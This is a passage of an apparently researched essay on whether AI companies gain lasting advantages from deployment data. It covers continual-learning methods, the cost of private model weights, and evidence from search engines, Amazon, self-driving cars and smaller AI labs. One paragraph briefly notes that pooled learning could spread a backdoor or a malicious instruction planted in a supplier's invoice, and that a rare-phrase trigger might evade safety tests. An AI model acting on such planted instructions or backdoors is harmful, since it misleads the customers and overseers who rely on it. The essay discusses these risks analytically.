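Internal use can also produce records of whole projects. SpaceX says a small team used Grok Build's own agents to rewrite the product in a few weeks, when it had expected the work to take several months (Faisal, 2026, *Cursor Is Now Grok Build*). This is the company's claim about its own product, and the work was software engineering, not AI research. But a project like that has a result the company can measure, such as whether the new version is faster.

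A company may even have enough staff for something like Cursor's loop. Cursor says a single attempt at a task can now use hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the average session is 200,000 tokens, a round of two billion tokens takes 10,000 sessions, which 1,000 engineers could produce in a day by starting ten each. These numbers are made up but plausible, and they suggest that a large AI company could run roughly one round per working day without any customers. The sessions would be much less varied than Cursor's because they would mostly involve one company's code, but that is the code a research-only loop has to work on.

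This considerably weakens the case for wide deployment if the aim is to automate the engineering side of AI research. Reed partly accepts this, since he makes an exception for coding at companies that are their own customers. It weakens his broader claim much less, because Anthropic's models won't learn how to negotiate a lease or run a hospital ward from its engineers' sessions, no matter how many are recorded.

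Choosing which experiments to run is harder to learn this way. A researcher will keep an agent's code if it runs the experiment she asked for, even if the experiment was a bad idea. A better reward would depend on what the experiment found, but a large training run can take weeks to produce a result, and no company does many of them. Millions more people building websites would not add to these results, but customers who do AI research elsewhere would if their employers agreed to share their findings.

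## How a model can go on learning after release

Composer keeps learning because Cursor replaces it with an updated version every few hours. With most other released models, anything a copy learns in use has to be stored outside the weights, usually as text. Text is cheap to store and easy to correct, but it can't hold everything. Changing the weights can teach a model more, but it risks damaging what the model already knows and becomes very expensive if every user gets a separate set of weights.

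### From notes to new weights

The simplest method is to leave the experience in the text the model is reading. The model caches intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text before generating the next one. This cache vanishes when the session ends. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form new ones.

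Long sessions also take a lot of memory. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) points out that the cache grows in proportion to the text and can outgrow the weights. For example, a model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes. If its cache needs 128 kilobytes per token, the cache will be larger than the model after about 125,000 tokens. Agents can fill their context quickly. Aubakirova and Bornstein, investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, write in *Why We Need Continual Learning* (2026) that agents often fail after 20 to 100 steps because they lose track of what they are doing.

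Written notes can carry information from one session to the next. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that when Claude seems to remember a user, it is consulting a separate database, much as it would read an attached file. A retrieval system searches such notes, or a firm's documents, and adds the relevant ones to the text the model reads. Storage costs almost nothing, but every note the model reads takes up room in its context, and the system has to find the right one.

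Whatever the writer leaves out of a note is lost. Patel's saxophone students have this problem because they can pass on advice but not practice. Aubakirova and Bornstein give the example of medical scans, where nobody can fully describe in words the visual texture that distinguishes a tumour from a harmless mark.

Learning from context may become good enough anyway. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI quoted in Transformer, expects larger systems to produce "something indistinguishable from how humans do it". Prompting once looked like a hack, and it improved with each new model. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* adds that continual learning isn't obviously necessary for any particular goal. For example, a language model may learn a new field less efficiently than a mathematician does and still discover something in it.

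An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that a company trains while leaving the original weights unchanged. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while two 4,096-by-16 matrices have about 131,000 in total, less than 1% as many. An adapter persists between sessions, and the company can remove it if something goes wrong. Transformer reports that an adapter takes up about as much memory as a short iPhone video, and that Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models this way. It also reports that adapters work for small changes but not for large changes in skill.

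Updating all of a model's weights puts the fewest limits on what it can learn, and what it learns lasts after the session ends. But the company has to pay for the training, test each new version and store a full copy of it. The update may also make the model worse at something else.

### Forgetting and replay

Training a network on a new example can make it get an old one wrong, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. A network with two weights shows how this happens. It multiplies its two inputs by the weights and adds the results. Both weights start at 1, so for the inputs (1, 1) it gives 2, which is correct. We then train it to give 3 for the inputs (1, 0). Because the second input is zero, training changes only the first weight, which rises to 3. The network now gets the new example right, but it gives 4 for the old one. With weights of 3 and −1 it would get both right, but training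 on the new example alone can't change the second weight.

The oldest remedy is *replay*, which mixes old examples into the new training. If we alternate the two questions, the network settles on 3 and −1. Infinite Faculty traces the idea partly to a theory of the brain in which the hippocampus stores experiences quickly and the cortex learns from them gradually. But a model with many skills needs many old examples. To replay deployment experience, the AI company would also have to keep its customers' records.

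Large models may forget less than small ones. Infinite Faculty argues that developers already train language models in several stages on very different data, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Transformer, however, mentions some evidence that forgetting gets worse with size. The argument from training stages is convincing, but engineers plan those stages and choose the data, so it is weaker evidence about thousands of updates from whatever customers happen to be doing.

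### Learning from the model's own answers

Another remedy is to train on the model's own answers instead of someone else's. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this on a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones, then measured how much it had forgotten about clothing. Any even answer counted as correct for a picture of an even digit.

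Suppose the picture shows a 4 and the network already answers "4". RL rewards that answer and changes the network very little. An answer sheet might instead say "2", which is also even, and training on it would force a large change for no benefit. The network forgot more when it learned from arbitrary answer sheets than when it learned by RL. The same pattern appeared when a language model was trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and when a simulated robot was trained to pick up a can. RL improved the new skill with little loss elsewhere, while supervised fine-tuning (training on fixed correct answers) improved it but weakened older abilities.

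They measured how far a model had drifted with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the probability that the original model gave to answer $y$ on request $x$, and $\pi$ is the trained model's probability. The result is zero if the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model gives less probability to answers that were likely under the original. Drift on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. When the researchers chose training answers for the small network that required the least possible drift, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than RL. So RL seems to reduce forgetting mainly because it keeps the model close to the original.

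Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that models trained with RL forget less, using Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. RL often includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, but removing it made little difference in most of their tests. They attribute RL's advantage to training on the model's own current answers. Using answers from the starting model alone wasn't enough, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data could greatly reduce forgetting. This suggests that a company could update a deployed model in batches, using sessions with a recent version.

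RL needs a reward, though, and many jobs don't supply one. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a demonstration instead. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives a request and an expert's answer. Another copy, the student, receives only the request and writes its own answer. Training then moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's. Kleine Buening and colleagues did much the same with a user's next message in place of the demonstration.

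The method worked well on a model with 7 billion weights. It learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning one after another and kept each skill while it learned the next. With supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined once training moved on. The researchers also taught the model about natural disasters that had happened after its original training, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. These are the percentages of questions it then answered correctly:

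| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 |
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Untrained model given the right article | 91 | 100 |

An indirect question might be which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025. Self-distillation taught the model to use the facts rather than just repeat them, but it still did slightly worse than a model given the right article. That supports the view that learning from context will be enough, although in practice a retrieval system won't always find the right article.

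Retrieval also seems better than updating the model for exact details. Researchers at Georgia Tech invented events for the years 2030 to 2035 and taught them to several models with a method called Synapse, according to Inc. Russia. With Synapse, Llama 3.1 answered 74% of questions correctly, compared with 63% with one of the best alternative methods. But the updated models sometimes got worse at figures such as a hurricane's wind speed, for which searching a database still worked better.

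Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It relies on the model's ability to learn from an example in its context, so it did worse than supervised fine-tuning at 3 billion weights but four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion, a promising trend for much larger models. The models still forgot some of what they had learned before. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from noisy demonstrations and user conversations to future work. The tests also covered only three skills with expert demonstrations, far fewer than an employee would pick up in a year.

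Later work tries to explain and refine the method. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that supervised fine-tuning overwrites old ways of reaching an answer, while self-distillation can preserve them. *iSDFT* (2026) treats the original method as an extreme case, in which the student is trained to copy the teacher completely, and lets researchers limit the teacher's influence.

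### Parts that learn at different speeds

Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, changes the network itself. In an ordinary language model, the part that handles the current text updates with every token but keeps nothing afterward, while the weights that hold long-term knowledge stay fixed after training. Google's design, called Hope, adds a chain of blocks that update at rates between these extremes. One block might update every thousand tokens and another every million. Fast blocks can pick up the details of a current project, while slow blocks are less easily disrupted by a single unusual session.

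Behrouz and colleagues added a "sleep" phase, in which the model stops taking requests. The model activates unused weights in the slower blocks and trains them to reproduce what the faster blocks have learned. Then it "dreams" by generating practice examples and training on the useful ones. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) describes a simpler version, in which a model goes over its context several times before discarding it. More passes improved the model's reasoning about the discarded text, on synthetic tasks and a mathematics benchmark.

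In one of Google's tests, models learned to translate two languages they had never seen, Manchu and Kalamang. A model that relied on context lost most of its gains when it learned the languages one after the other. Hope with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well this way as when it learned each language separately. A model trained with supervised fine-tuning forgot at least one of the languages so badly that it did worse than the model relying on context.

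A test on new facts shows more clearly which parts of the method help. After training on 200 passages, a model answered questions about them without seeing them again. It scored 31.9% before training and 32.0% after plain fine-tuning. SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training data, reached 43.2%. The sleep method reached 44.3% with an ordinary two-level network and 46.2% with four levels, but only 36.2% with four levels and no dreaming. On this test, dreaming, in which the model generates its own practice material, helped much more than the extra levels.

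Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". He thinks a true continual learner would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was solving. Google's tests gave the model both the data and the task. The Hope models in the 2025 work had only about a billion weights. Ali Behrouz himself doubted that the design would be enough.

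A model can edit its own weights without training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights did this, raising its accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. Three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

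### Merging copies that have learned different things

These experiments mostly improve a single model, whereas pooling has to combine what many copies have learned. The obvious method, averaging their weights, can fail even when two copies have learned the same thing. For example, a network might multiply its input by one weight and then by another. If one copy has weights of 4 and 1 and another has 1 and 4, both multiply the input by 4, but the averaged copy has two weights of 2.5 and multiplies it by 6.25. Copies that start from the same release and change only slightly are easier to average, but Aubakirova and Bornstein say that even blending a model's old and new weights is brittle at scale.

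An AI company can avoid this problem by pooling the experience instead of the weights, then training one model on all the records or on outputs from the separate copies. AGIBOT's robots pooled their experience by sending their attempts to a central computer. This only works if customers let their records leave the firm. The lessons may also contradict each other. If one firm books software subscriptions under IT and another under overheads, either the shared model has to learn that the answer depends on the customer, or the rule has to stay in each firm's notes. Before release, the company also has to check that the merged model hasn't lost a skill that some customer relies on.

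Pooling makes bad data more dangerous, because a lesson from one customer can affect all the others. Patel worries about deliberate backdoors, but an agent could also pick up a malicious instruction from a supplier's invoice. Someone can find and delete the instruction if it is stored in a firm's notes, but Aubakirova and Bornstein say there is no equivalent way to remove a lesson from the weights. They add that even harmless training data on a narrow subject can make a model misbehave more broadly. Pooling could also leak private data, since a model trained on one hospital's records might repeat a patient's details to another hospital's staff.

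Frequent updates also undermine safety testing. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a keynote talk, points out that many methods of evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that doesn't change. Patel suggests that if governments want safety evaluations, they should inspect AI companies monthly or quarterly instead of testing each model before release. Updating in batches would help, because a company could test each batch and go back to the previous version if it found a problem. But those tests could easily miss a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase.

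### What private weights cost

An AI company could avoid merging by giving every user a private model, but each would be very expensive to run. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch weights from memory, which takes much longer than doing one user's arithmetic. Companies therefore process many users' requests together, so that each fetch serves all of them. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel puts the efficient batch size above 2,400 sequences for a model like DeepSeek V3, which uses only some of its weights for each token. He estimates that running private weights for one person might reduce compute efficiency by a factor of more than 100.

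A rough calculation gives a similar figure. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. A batch of 2,400 sequences needs nearly all the weights, but the sequences share them, so the system fetches 671 ÷ 2,400, or about 0.28 billion, weights per token. For a lone user, it has to fetch the full 37 billion, about 132 times as many. This calculation leaves out the memory for the context and the cost of keeping 671 billion private weights ready while the user is idle.

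A firm with 800 employees, each running three agents at once, could fill the batch, so private weights might make sense for large organisations. Adapters avoid most of the penalty for everyone else, because users share the original weights and each needs only a small addition. Private weights will also become cheaper if smaller models come to match today's large ones, as Infinite Faculty predicts. For now, AI companies have a strong reason to pool what their models learn, because one shared model is much cheaper to run than a million private ones.

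### What products do now

As of late 2026, there is no public evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google offers a flagship model whose weights update continuously from use. Their products adapt through context, notes and retrieval. Google Research publicised its sleep method in a post on 27 October, but Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* treats it as a design Google hasn't yet shipped.

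Smaller companies have gone further, usually with open-weight models. Composer is one example. Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, lets customers connect an open model to their software, collect feedback on its work and retrain it automatically. Inc. Russia reports that Harvey and Rogo use the platform to teach models to analyse contracts and value businesses. Engram, whose founders appear in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, wants to put a whole team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that the model holds as much knowledge of the company as someone who has worked there for several years.

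Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The published methods don't yet meet that description, because none has been shown to let a model learn a job over months from its own unsorted experience. The large AI companies may have better methods they haven't announced.

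## Whether usage data gave firms a lasting lead in search, retail and driving

Search engines and online shops have learned from their users for decades without a solution to continual learning. Their history offers some evidence on Patel's prediction that the AI company with the most deployment will pull further ahead. Some of the firms with the most users kept their lead, but data may not have been the reason.

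People who credit usage data for a firm's lead usually point to a *data network effect*, a loop in which more users yield more data, which improves the product, which attracts more users. When someone searches for "jaguar top speed" and clicks the third result, the search engine gets a small hint that this result should rank higher. A rival with a tenth of the users gets a tenth as many hints. With a better ranking, the next person finds the answer sooner and is slightly more likely to come back.

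Ordinary network effects don't involve learning. A telephone becomes more useful as your friends get one, even if the telephone company never studies their calls. Hagiu (2024) points out in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* that an ordinary network effect depends on a firm's current users, whereas a firm that learns from data can still benefit from users who have left.

### When the loop protects a leader

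Whether usage data gives a firm a lasting lead depends largely on how long more data keeps improving the product. If the product gets noticeably better with every tenfold increase in data, the firm with the most data will stay ahead. But if it stops improving after a million examples, a rival with a million has caught up with a leader that has a billion.

Data can also go stale. Searches from 2019 don't help much with today's news. If old data soon become useless, a rival that attracts as many users as the leader can match its useful data within months. But if the leader has ten times as many users, it still collects fresh data ten times as fast. Staleness therefore reduces the advantage of starting early much more than the advantage of being big.

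The loop also requires that what a product learns from one user improves it for others. Google Maps can use one driver's slow journey to warn the drivers behind. A Nest thermostat mostly learns when one household likes the heating on, which gives that household a reason to keep it but doesn't improve it for other households. Patel's assistant that has learned which invoices a finance director queries is more like the thermostat.

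### An entrant with no data

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model a market in which an established firm and an entrant compete for the same customers month after month. Each can sell below cost to attract customers and learn from them. Firm $i$'s product is worth $s_i$ before any learning, plus $f_i(n)$ once the firm has served the market for $n$ months. If learning from each customer helps all of them, the entrant ($E$) takes the market from the incumbent ($I$) when

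$$s_E + L_E \ge s_I + L_I, \qquad L_i = (1-\delta)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\delta^j f_i(N_i+j)$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of months the firm has served the market, and $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, is how much next month counts relative to this one. $L_i$ is a weighted average of what the firm's learning would be worth in each future month if it served everyone from now on, with earlier months counting more. So a firm that is behind today can still win if it would soon become better.

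Suppose the incumbent has learned all it can, which makes its product worth an extra $10 a month. The entrant has learned nothing, but each month of serving the market adds $2 to its product's monthly value until the gain also reaches $10. With $\delta = 0.9$, $L_I$ is 10 and $L_E$ is about 7.37, so the entrant can win if its product is worth $2.63 a month more in other ways. If the entrant needed 50 months to learn as much, adding 20 cents each month, that figure would rise to $8.21. If instead better algorithms let it get $14 of value from the same five months of data, $L_E$ would be 10.32, and it would win with an otherwise identical product.

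The entrant survives its bad early months by charging less, expecting to profit later. This works more smoothly in the model than it would in reality, because Hagiu and Wright assume that everyone has perfect information. The result also changes if both products have to be free. Customers then choose whichever is better today, and the entrant in my example would need the full $10 advantage. Web search is already free, so a rival can't undercut Google without paying people to search.

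The entrant faces the same hurdle if each firm learns only about individual customers, but the winner then earns less, because customers foresee becoming attached to it and want a better deal at the start. When a product learns both about each customer and from all its customers together, people have a reason to choose the one they expect others to choose, since it will improve fastest and they will probably stay with it. Hagiu and Wright think Google probably benefits from this even though trying Bing costs nothing.

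### Amazon's forecasts

Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, used Amazon's sales records to compare two ways of having more data. Amazon forecasts how much of each product it will sell, and it can have records for more products or longer records for each one. In theory, the forecast error should shrink in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}$$

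where $N$ is the number of products and $T$ is the number of periods for which a product has been on sale. Quadrupling either number should halve its part of the error. In practice, longer histories improved the forecasts, but adding products made essentially no difference.

Three years of sales records for a particular kettle help a retailer forecast sales of that kettle, but records of a million other products hardly help. A smaller shop that had sold the kettle for three years might therefore forecast its sales about as well.

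The result is some evidence against the idea that experience in one job improves an AI system at another, but it may be due more to the forecasting method than to the data. A method that can't detect what kettles and toasters have in common can't use records about toasters to improve its forecasts for kettles. Language models, by contrast, became much more capable when developers trained them on a wide variety of text.

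### Why rare queries matter most

Measuring what a search engine learns from its users is hard because common queries are often easy. Nearly everyone who types "facebook" wants the same website, so a high click rate for that query doesn't show that the engine has learned anything. To avoid this problem, *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) followed fairly new queries that later became moderately popular, about 8,000 on one search engine and 10,000 on another.

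Over a query's first 1,000 clicks, the share of searches that led to a click rose by about two percentage points, from roughly 70%, with the fastest improvement at the start. On one of the engines, He and colleagues found that about 98% of clicks throughout went to pages the engine already knew, so the improvement seems to have come from better ranking rather than from better pages appearing.

A gain of two points may matter more than it seems to. He and his colleagues imagine an entrant that could achieve 60% without any user data, competing with established engines at about 70%. A gain of two or three points would then be 20–30% of the gap between them. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns Bing and has an interest in showing that Google's size gives it an advantage, but their estimates are fairly modest.

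Using Yahoo search data, Schäfer and Sapi (2020) found in *Learning from Data and Network Effects* that results for a keyword improve as more people search for it. Their 2023 paper, *Complementarities in learning from data*, found that the engine learns more efficiently from many users when it has more data on each of them. For example, an engine that knows someone follows American football can better interpret their search for "jaguars" and learn more from their click. If so, a rival that received Google's searches without the users' histories would get only part of the benefit.

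Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, estimated the learning curve from Bing's own logs, using 43,991 queries that were new to it. They measured how often users clicked the top result. Interest in a news story may fade as a query ages, so they counted only the changes in clicks that they could attribute to a different result coming top. Their estimate of the click rate after $n$ searches is

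$$r(n) = \alpha + \beta\,\frac{n^{1-\theta}-1}{1-\theta}$$

with $\alpha = 0.181$, $\beta = 0.0056$ and $\theta = 0.946$. Because $\theta$ is close to 1, the click rate rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of the number of searches. If Bing has seen a query once before, nine more searches raise the click rate by about 1.4 percentage points. If it has seen the query 1,000 times, nine more raise it by less than 0.01.

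Rare queries matter mainly because a smaller search engine gets so few of them. An engine with a tenth of the leader's traffic still gets a popular query many thousands of times, but a query that the leader gets 20 times a year may reach the smaller engine only twice. More than 38.7% of searches on Bing are for queries that people type fewer than 100 times a year.

The formula overstates the leader's advantage on some common queries. It implies a large advantage because ten times as many searches raise the click rate by a similar amount, however many searches an engine already has. But more data can't improve the top result for "facebook", which is already correct. Allcott and colleagues had to extrapolate to popular queries, since few new queries become popular, and He and colleagues found signs that learning slows after about 1,000 clicks.

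Rare queries also overlap in meaning more than their wording suggests. A study by He and colleagues grouped 1.1 billion of them by the pages people clicked and found only about a tenth as many different intentions. A search engine can therefore use what it learned from a common query to answer a rare one. More data helped the engine find these connections, which favours larger engines. But a language model can often identify "radiator cold at bottom" and "heating only works at top" as the same problem without click data, so this part of the leader's advantage may be shrinking.

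Old searches seem to improve results less than recent ones. The economists Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker studied what happened when search engines began deleting their logs sooner, under pressure from European regulators, and found little evidence that results became less accurate. This suggests that a long archive doesn't do much to protect a search engine from competitors. The study offers little evidence about whether larger engines have an advantage, because a large engine that deletes its logs after a few months still has far more recent searches than a small one.

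### Whether better results attract users

Better search results bring a firm more users, and so more data, only if people notice the improvement and switch. To test whether they do, Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,354 US desktop search users, nearly all of whom used Google.

When the researchers required Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2% moved to Bing. When they offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted. A third of those people chose to stay with Bing after the payment ended, and many of them said it was better than they had expected. Other users were offered $10 to change their default to Bing for two days. Of those who accepted, 46% were still using Bing two months later, though many said they had forgotten to switch back or had not bothered to.

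The researchers' browser extension reversed the order of search results for some Bing users. These users thought less of Bing, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a nine-point drop. Still, if people will put up with results in the wrong order, the feedback loop between search quality and usage looks weak.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that giving Bing all of Google's data on searches and clicks would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5% to 24.8% and leave Google's market share at about 89%. If people were instead fully attentive, could switch effortlessly and had accurate beliefs about quality, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%. Habit and unfamiliarity therefore seem to protect Google much more than its data does. The researchers call the data estimate speculative, and it doesn't include other advantages of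 size, such as spreading the cost of indexing the web over more users. They have conflicts of interest on both sides, since three of them used to work at Microsoft Research and another has done litigation consulting for Google.

### The Google case

The US Department of Justice sued Google in 2020, and in 2024 a federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The court found that a search engine's size affects its quality, and that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined. But the judgment cites internal Google experiments suggesting that the company could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue. These findings are compatible, because Google's data could improve its results while its position as the default search engine, for which it pays browser and phone companies about $26 billion a year, does more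 to keep its users.

Tech Brew (2025) reported that the department proposed that Google sell its Chrome browser, stop paying to be the default on other companies' products, and share data with rivals for ten years. In September 2025 the court declined to force a sale of Chrome but ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index and user-interaction data. Google appealed in January 2026.

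If rivals do get Google's data, the effect on their search results will be a much better test of its value than any simulation. A large improvement for rare queries would suggest that Allcott and colleagues have underestimated that value. Even then, the rivals' market shares might barely change, because people would still have to try the improved product.

Hagiu and Wright also warn that forced data sharing could backfire. An entrant that expects to receive the leader's data soon has less reason to subsidise customers now, and if it is certain to get the data after one period, it stops subsidising them altogether. The leader then faces less competition and can charge more until the data arrive. This matters less in search, where users don't pay, than it would for a paid AI service.

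### Tesla and Waymo

Self-driving cars seem to offer a cleaner test, because two companies took very different approaches to data. By 2025, Tesla's customers had driven billions of miles with its driver-assistance software while remaining responsible for the car. Waymo, Google's sister company, runs a far smaller fleet of its own, which in July 2025 passed 100 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat.

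Although Tesla's fleet had driven the most miles, Waymo achieved a driverless service much earlier. Waymo opened one to the public in Phoenix in 2020, whereas Tesla started its ride service in Austin in June 2025, initially with an employee in the passenger seat. This is evidence against the view that fleet size would decide which company could do without a driver first.

Fleet data may still be valuable. Waymo's cars have lidar and radar as well as cameras, use detailed maps, and operate in areas the company has chosen. Tesla relies on cameras and wants its software to work almost anywhere, which is a harder problem and could take longer to solve even with much better data.

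Miles also differ in how much a company can learn from them. An uneventful mile on a motorway teaches a good driving system very little. When a Tesla owner grabs the wheel, the company learns that the owner was worried, but it can't observe what the car would have done next. Waymo's driverless cars have to handle the situation themselves, so Waymo sees the outcome of its own system's decisions. Waymo has also driven billions of miles in simulation, where it can replay an awkward junction with a cyclist arriving a second earlier.

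Tesla's fleet should be most useful for learning about rare events. US road crashes kill about one person for every 80 million miles driven, so even 100 million miles contains few of the situations that lead to a death. A company with billions of miles will encounter many more, but it can learn from them only if its cars recognise that something unusual happened and send back the recording. This advantage could become more important as the systems improve and the remaining mistakes get rarer, so the first company to launch in Phoenix may not have the better driving system in ten years.

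### What carries over to AI models

Diminishing returns and the importance of rare cases very likely both carry over to AI models. The coding assistant with the most users will be the first to encounter an obscure bug in a little-used software library, though its rivals may already handle common requests just as well.

Search engines, though, get feedback unusually easily and quickly. Hagiu thinks naturally strong data loops are rare, and gives Google search, Google Maps and Spotify as examples. He thinks they are weak in credit scoring and venture investing, where use reveals little or outcomes take years. An AI system that writes contracts or approves loans would have the same problem. If even search engines get only modest gains from very large amounts of quick feedback, we should be cautious about expecting huge gains where feedback is scarce and slow.

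Much of the most useful experience may also stay with one customer, as in Patel's invoice example. Hagiu notes that what a business's customised language model learns doesn't reach the general model. He also thinks competitors can usually get around a data advantage in more ways than an ordinary network effect, because they can buy data, use public collections or start from an open model. Cursor, for example, built Composer on the open model Kimi.

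Other differences from search could make the loop stronger for AI. A click on a recipe mostly helps a search engine rank recipes, whereas an AI model might learn something from one accounting task that improves its work on many others. Customers may also care more about quality. Users can scroll past poorly ranked search results, but a firm has good reason to change supplier if its AI bookkeeping system makes twice as many mistakes as a competitor's. The Bing experiment may therefore understate how readily businesses would move to a better AI system.

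These studies are less informative about whether a company could build a very capable model with no deployment at all. Allcott and colleagues estimate that Bing users click the top result for a brand-new query about 18% of the time, and that 5,000 searches for that query would raise the rate by roughly six percentage points. Bing therefore seems to reach most of that higher rate before anyone has typed the query, but it had already learned from billions of other searches, and none of these studies tested a search engine that had never had a user.

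## How laboratories with few users have caught up

Language models are a more direct test of the value of usage data than search engines, because several companies with few users have built strong models. If usage data were decisive, companies with enormous audiences should lead, and those with few users should fall further behind every year. A company that stays six months behind is improving about as fast as the leader, so even a steady lag is evidence against a self-reinforcing advantage.

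### Scores and users

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5 scores 150 on it, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months later, scores 158. These are Epoch AI's scores for models from companies with relatively few users, next to a leading model that a rival had already released:

| Model | Released | Score | Rival model | Rival's score |
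|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | o1 | 142.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 147.4 | o3 | 147.3 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 140.6 | o3 | 147.3 |
| GLM-4.6 (Zhipu) | September 2025 | 141.4 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April 2026 | 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 |

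Moonshot and Zhipu show no sign of falling further behind. Moonshot was about seven points behind in July 2025 and six in April 2026, and Zhipu went from nearly nine points behind to nearly eight. Each score is uncertain by several points, so small differences mean little.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is the clearest case because few people outside the industry had heard of it before its app topped the download charts in January 2025. Its V3 model, released the month before, scored slightly higher than the latest GPT-4o (129.4), although ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's reasoning models were well ahead of both. DeepSeek's own reasoning model, R1, followed four months after OpenAI's first, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of results on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML. DeepSeek's later models are weaker evidence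 because it had plenty of users by then.

Companies rarely publish comparable user numbers, so revenue has to serve as a rough guide for the others. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, took in $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) Zhipu's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If it doubled again in 2026, it would still be only about 0.3% of the more than $65 billion a year at which Anthropic was earning by August, a figure from Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*

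Revenue exaggerates the difference in use, because Chinese companies charge much less. But Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek also release their models' weights, so a bank can run GLM on its own computers without sending anything back to Zhipu. A popular open model can therefore be used for a lot of real work without its developer learning anything from it.

xAI and Xiaomi are less useful as tests. Grok 4 drew level with o3 about two years after xAI started, but Grok was also answering questions on X, Elon Musk's social network. xAI had a lot of compute as well. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5. Xiaomi makes phones and other devices as well as AI models, and Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* rates its data on how people use them as at least as good as Apple's or Google's.

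### Meta's audience

Meta, by contrast, has many users but has trailed the leading laboratories. Billions of people use WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, and Mark Zuckerberg said in May 2025 that Meta's AI assistant had reached a billion users a month. But the WeirdML analysis found that the largest Llama 3 model took more than a year to match GPT-4. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was disappointing compared with the leading models, and Meta reportedly discussed abandoning the largest version.

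Meta then recovered with its next major model, Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, less than three points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. Meta had an enormous audience both when Llama 4 flopped and when Muse Spark did well, so the audience explains neither result. The recovery more likely came from new staff, since Meta had been on an expensive hiring spree between the two releases.

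Meta's record is evidence against the idea that a company with billions of users will turn their messages into a better model. This fits what Han and colleagues found when they trained a Meta chatbot on users' heart reactions. Patel, who expects the advantage to come from data on real jobs, could still be right, because people mostly don't do their jobs in WhatsApp.

### How long the lag is

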